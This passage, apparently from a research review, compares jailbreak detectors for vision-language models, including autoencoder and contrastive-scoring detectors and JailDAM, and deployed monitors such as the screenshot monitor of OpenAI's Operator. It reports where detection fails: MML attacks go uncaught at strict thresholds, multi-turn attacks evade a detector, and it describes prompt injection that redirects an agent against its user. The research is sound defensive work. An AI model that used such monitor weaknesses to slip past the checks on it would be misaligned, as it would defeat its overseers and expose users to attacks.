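| LLaVA | 0.9997 | 0.9999 | 0.9636 | 0.9798 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9355 | 0.9820 |
| CogVLM | 0.9998 | 0.9999 | 0.8912 | 0.9677 |

A nearly perfect detector showed a clear weakness when only the harmless inputs were changed. On LLaVA, the average reconstruction error of harmless inputs was 0.0095 for SEED-Bench and 0.107 for MM-Vet2. Liang and colleagues had set the threshold at 0.075 to flag 10% of harmless inputs in a third collection, so a harmless MM-Vet2 input with the average error would have been flagged.

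A revised version of the paper, *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, adds FC-Attack and uses MM-Vet2 for the main results. The average AUC over six attacks is between 0.971 and 0.984, and the lowest AUC for a single attack is 0.880, for MML on CogVLM. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector catches an average of 49% of attacked inputs on LLaVA, 76% on Qwen2.5-VL and 72% on CogVLM, but it catches no MML inputs on any of the three models.

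The AUC for MML attacks on LLaVA is 0.96, but this figure doesn't show how much detection depends on the threshold. The MML inputs all scored between 0.44 and 0.54, while a few harmless inputs scored as high as 0.75. A threshold that flags 10% of harmless inputs is below the MML range and catches every attack, but one that flags 1% is above it and catches none. One harmless input that scored higher than an MML attack was a request for code to reproduce a figure.

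Liang and colleagues also added the undisguised harmful requests to the autoencoder's training data. On CogVLM, this raised AUC on the MML attack from 0.880 to 0.991 but lowered it on the JOOD attack from 0.968 to 0.901. The average AUC barely changed. They did not test attacks designed to manipulate the inner layers that the detector uses.

### What attack examples add

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision-Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) argues for training on known attacks. It first shows that JailDAM, a detector trained only on clean inputs, performs poorly on unfamiliar harmless inputs. Adding new kinds of harmless input, such as questions about medical images, cut JailDAM's AUC from 0.91 to 0.71. JailDAM still caught about 95% of attacks, but the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 95% to 57%.

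The proposed remedy also uses activations from an inner layer of the protected model. A trained network reduces them to 256 numbers, and the score is the distance to the nearest group of harmless training inputs minus the distance to the nearest group of attacks. An unusual harmless input is far from both, so the two distances partly cancel. A detector trained only on clean inputs would flag it because it uses only the first distance.

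For one large collection of jailbreaks, the researchers trained on two attack families and tested on a third. On LLaVA, the detector had an average AUC of 0.986 over 20 training runs, with a detection rate of 97.2% and a false positive rate of 15.2%. These figures cover a mixture of image and text-only attacks, so they don't show how well it detected image attacks or the unseen family separately. A false positive rate of 15% is far too high for screening ordinary traffic, and the paper recommends a stricter threshold in production.

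The detector, trained on known attacks, failed on conversations that begin innocently and become harmful over several turns. Adding five to ten examples of such conversations to the training data greatly improved its performance on them.

### Deployed systems

Some deployed products already screen images. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that views and controls a web browser much as a person would, and in May moved it to the o3 model (OpenAI, 2025). Operator is mainly exposed to prompt injection, in which instructions in a web page or email lead the agent to do something the user doesn't want. These instructions are usually readable text on the screen, with no altered pixels.

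OpenAI's *Operator System Card* lists active monitoring among Operator's safeguards. The card for the o3 version describes a monitor that takes in the current screenshot and pauses the agent if it detects anything suspicious. The same card reports that Operator asked for the user's confirmation in 94% of cases in an evaluation, but this figure measures a different safeguard.

Later figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models measure how often attacks succeeded in OpenAI's tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates of 2.94% to 3.77% for indirect prompt injections, which reach the model through material such as emails, web pages and uploaded files. These rates don't measure detection, because a model can resist an attack without any detector flagging it.

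To compare a deployed monitor with the research detectors, outsiders would need its false positive rate and its detection rate on attacks held out of training. It isn't clear that any lab's 2025 or 2026 system card gives these figures for an image or screen detector trained on known attacks.
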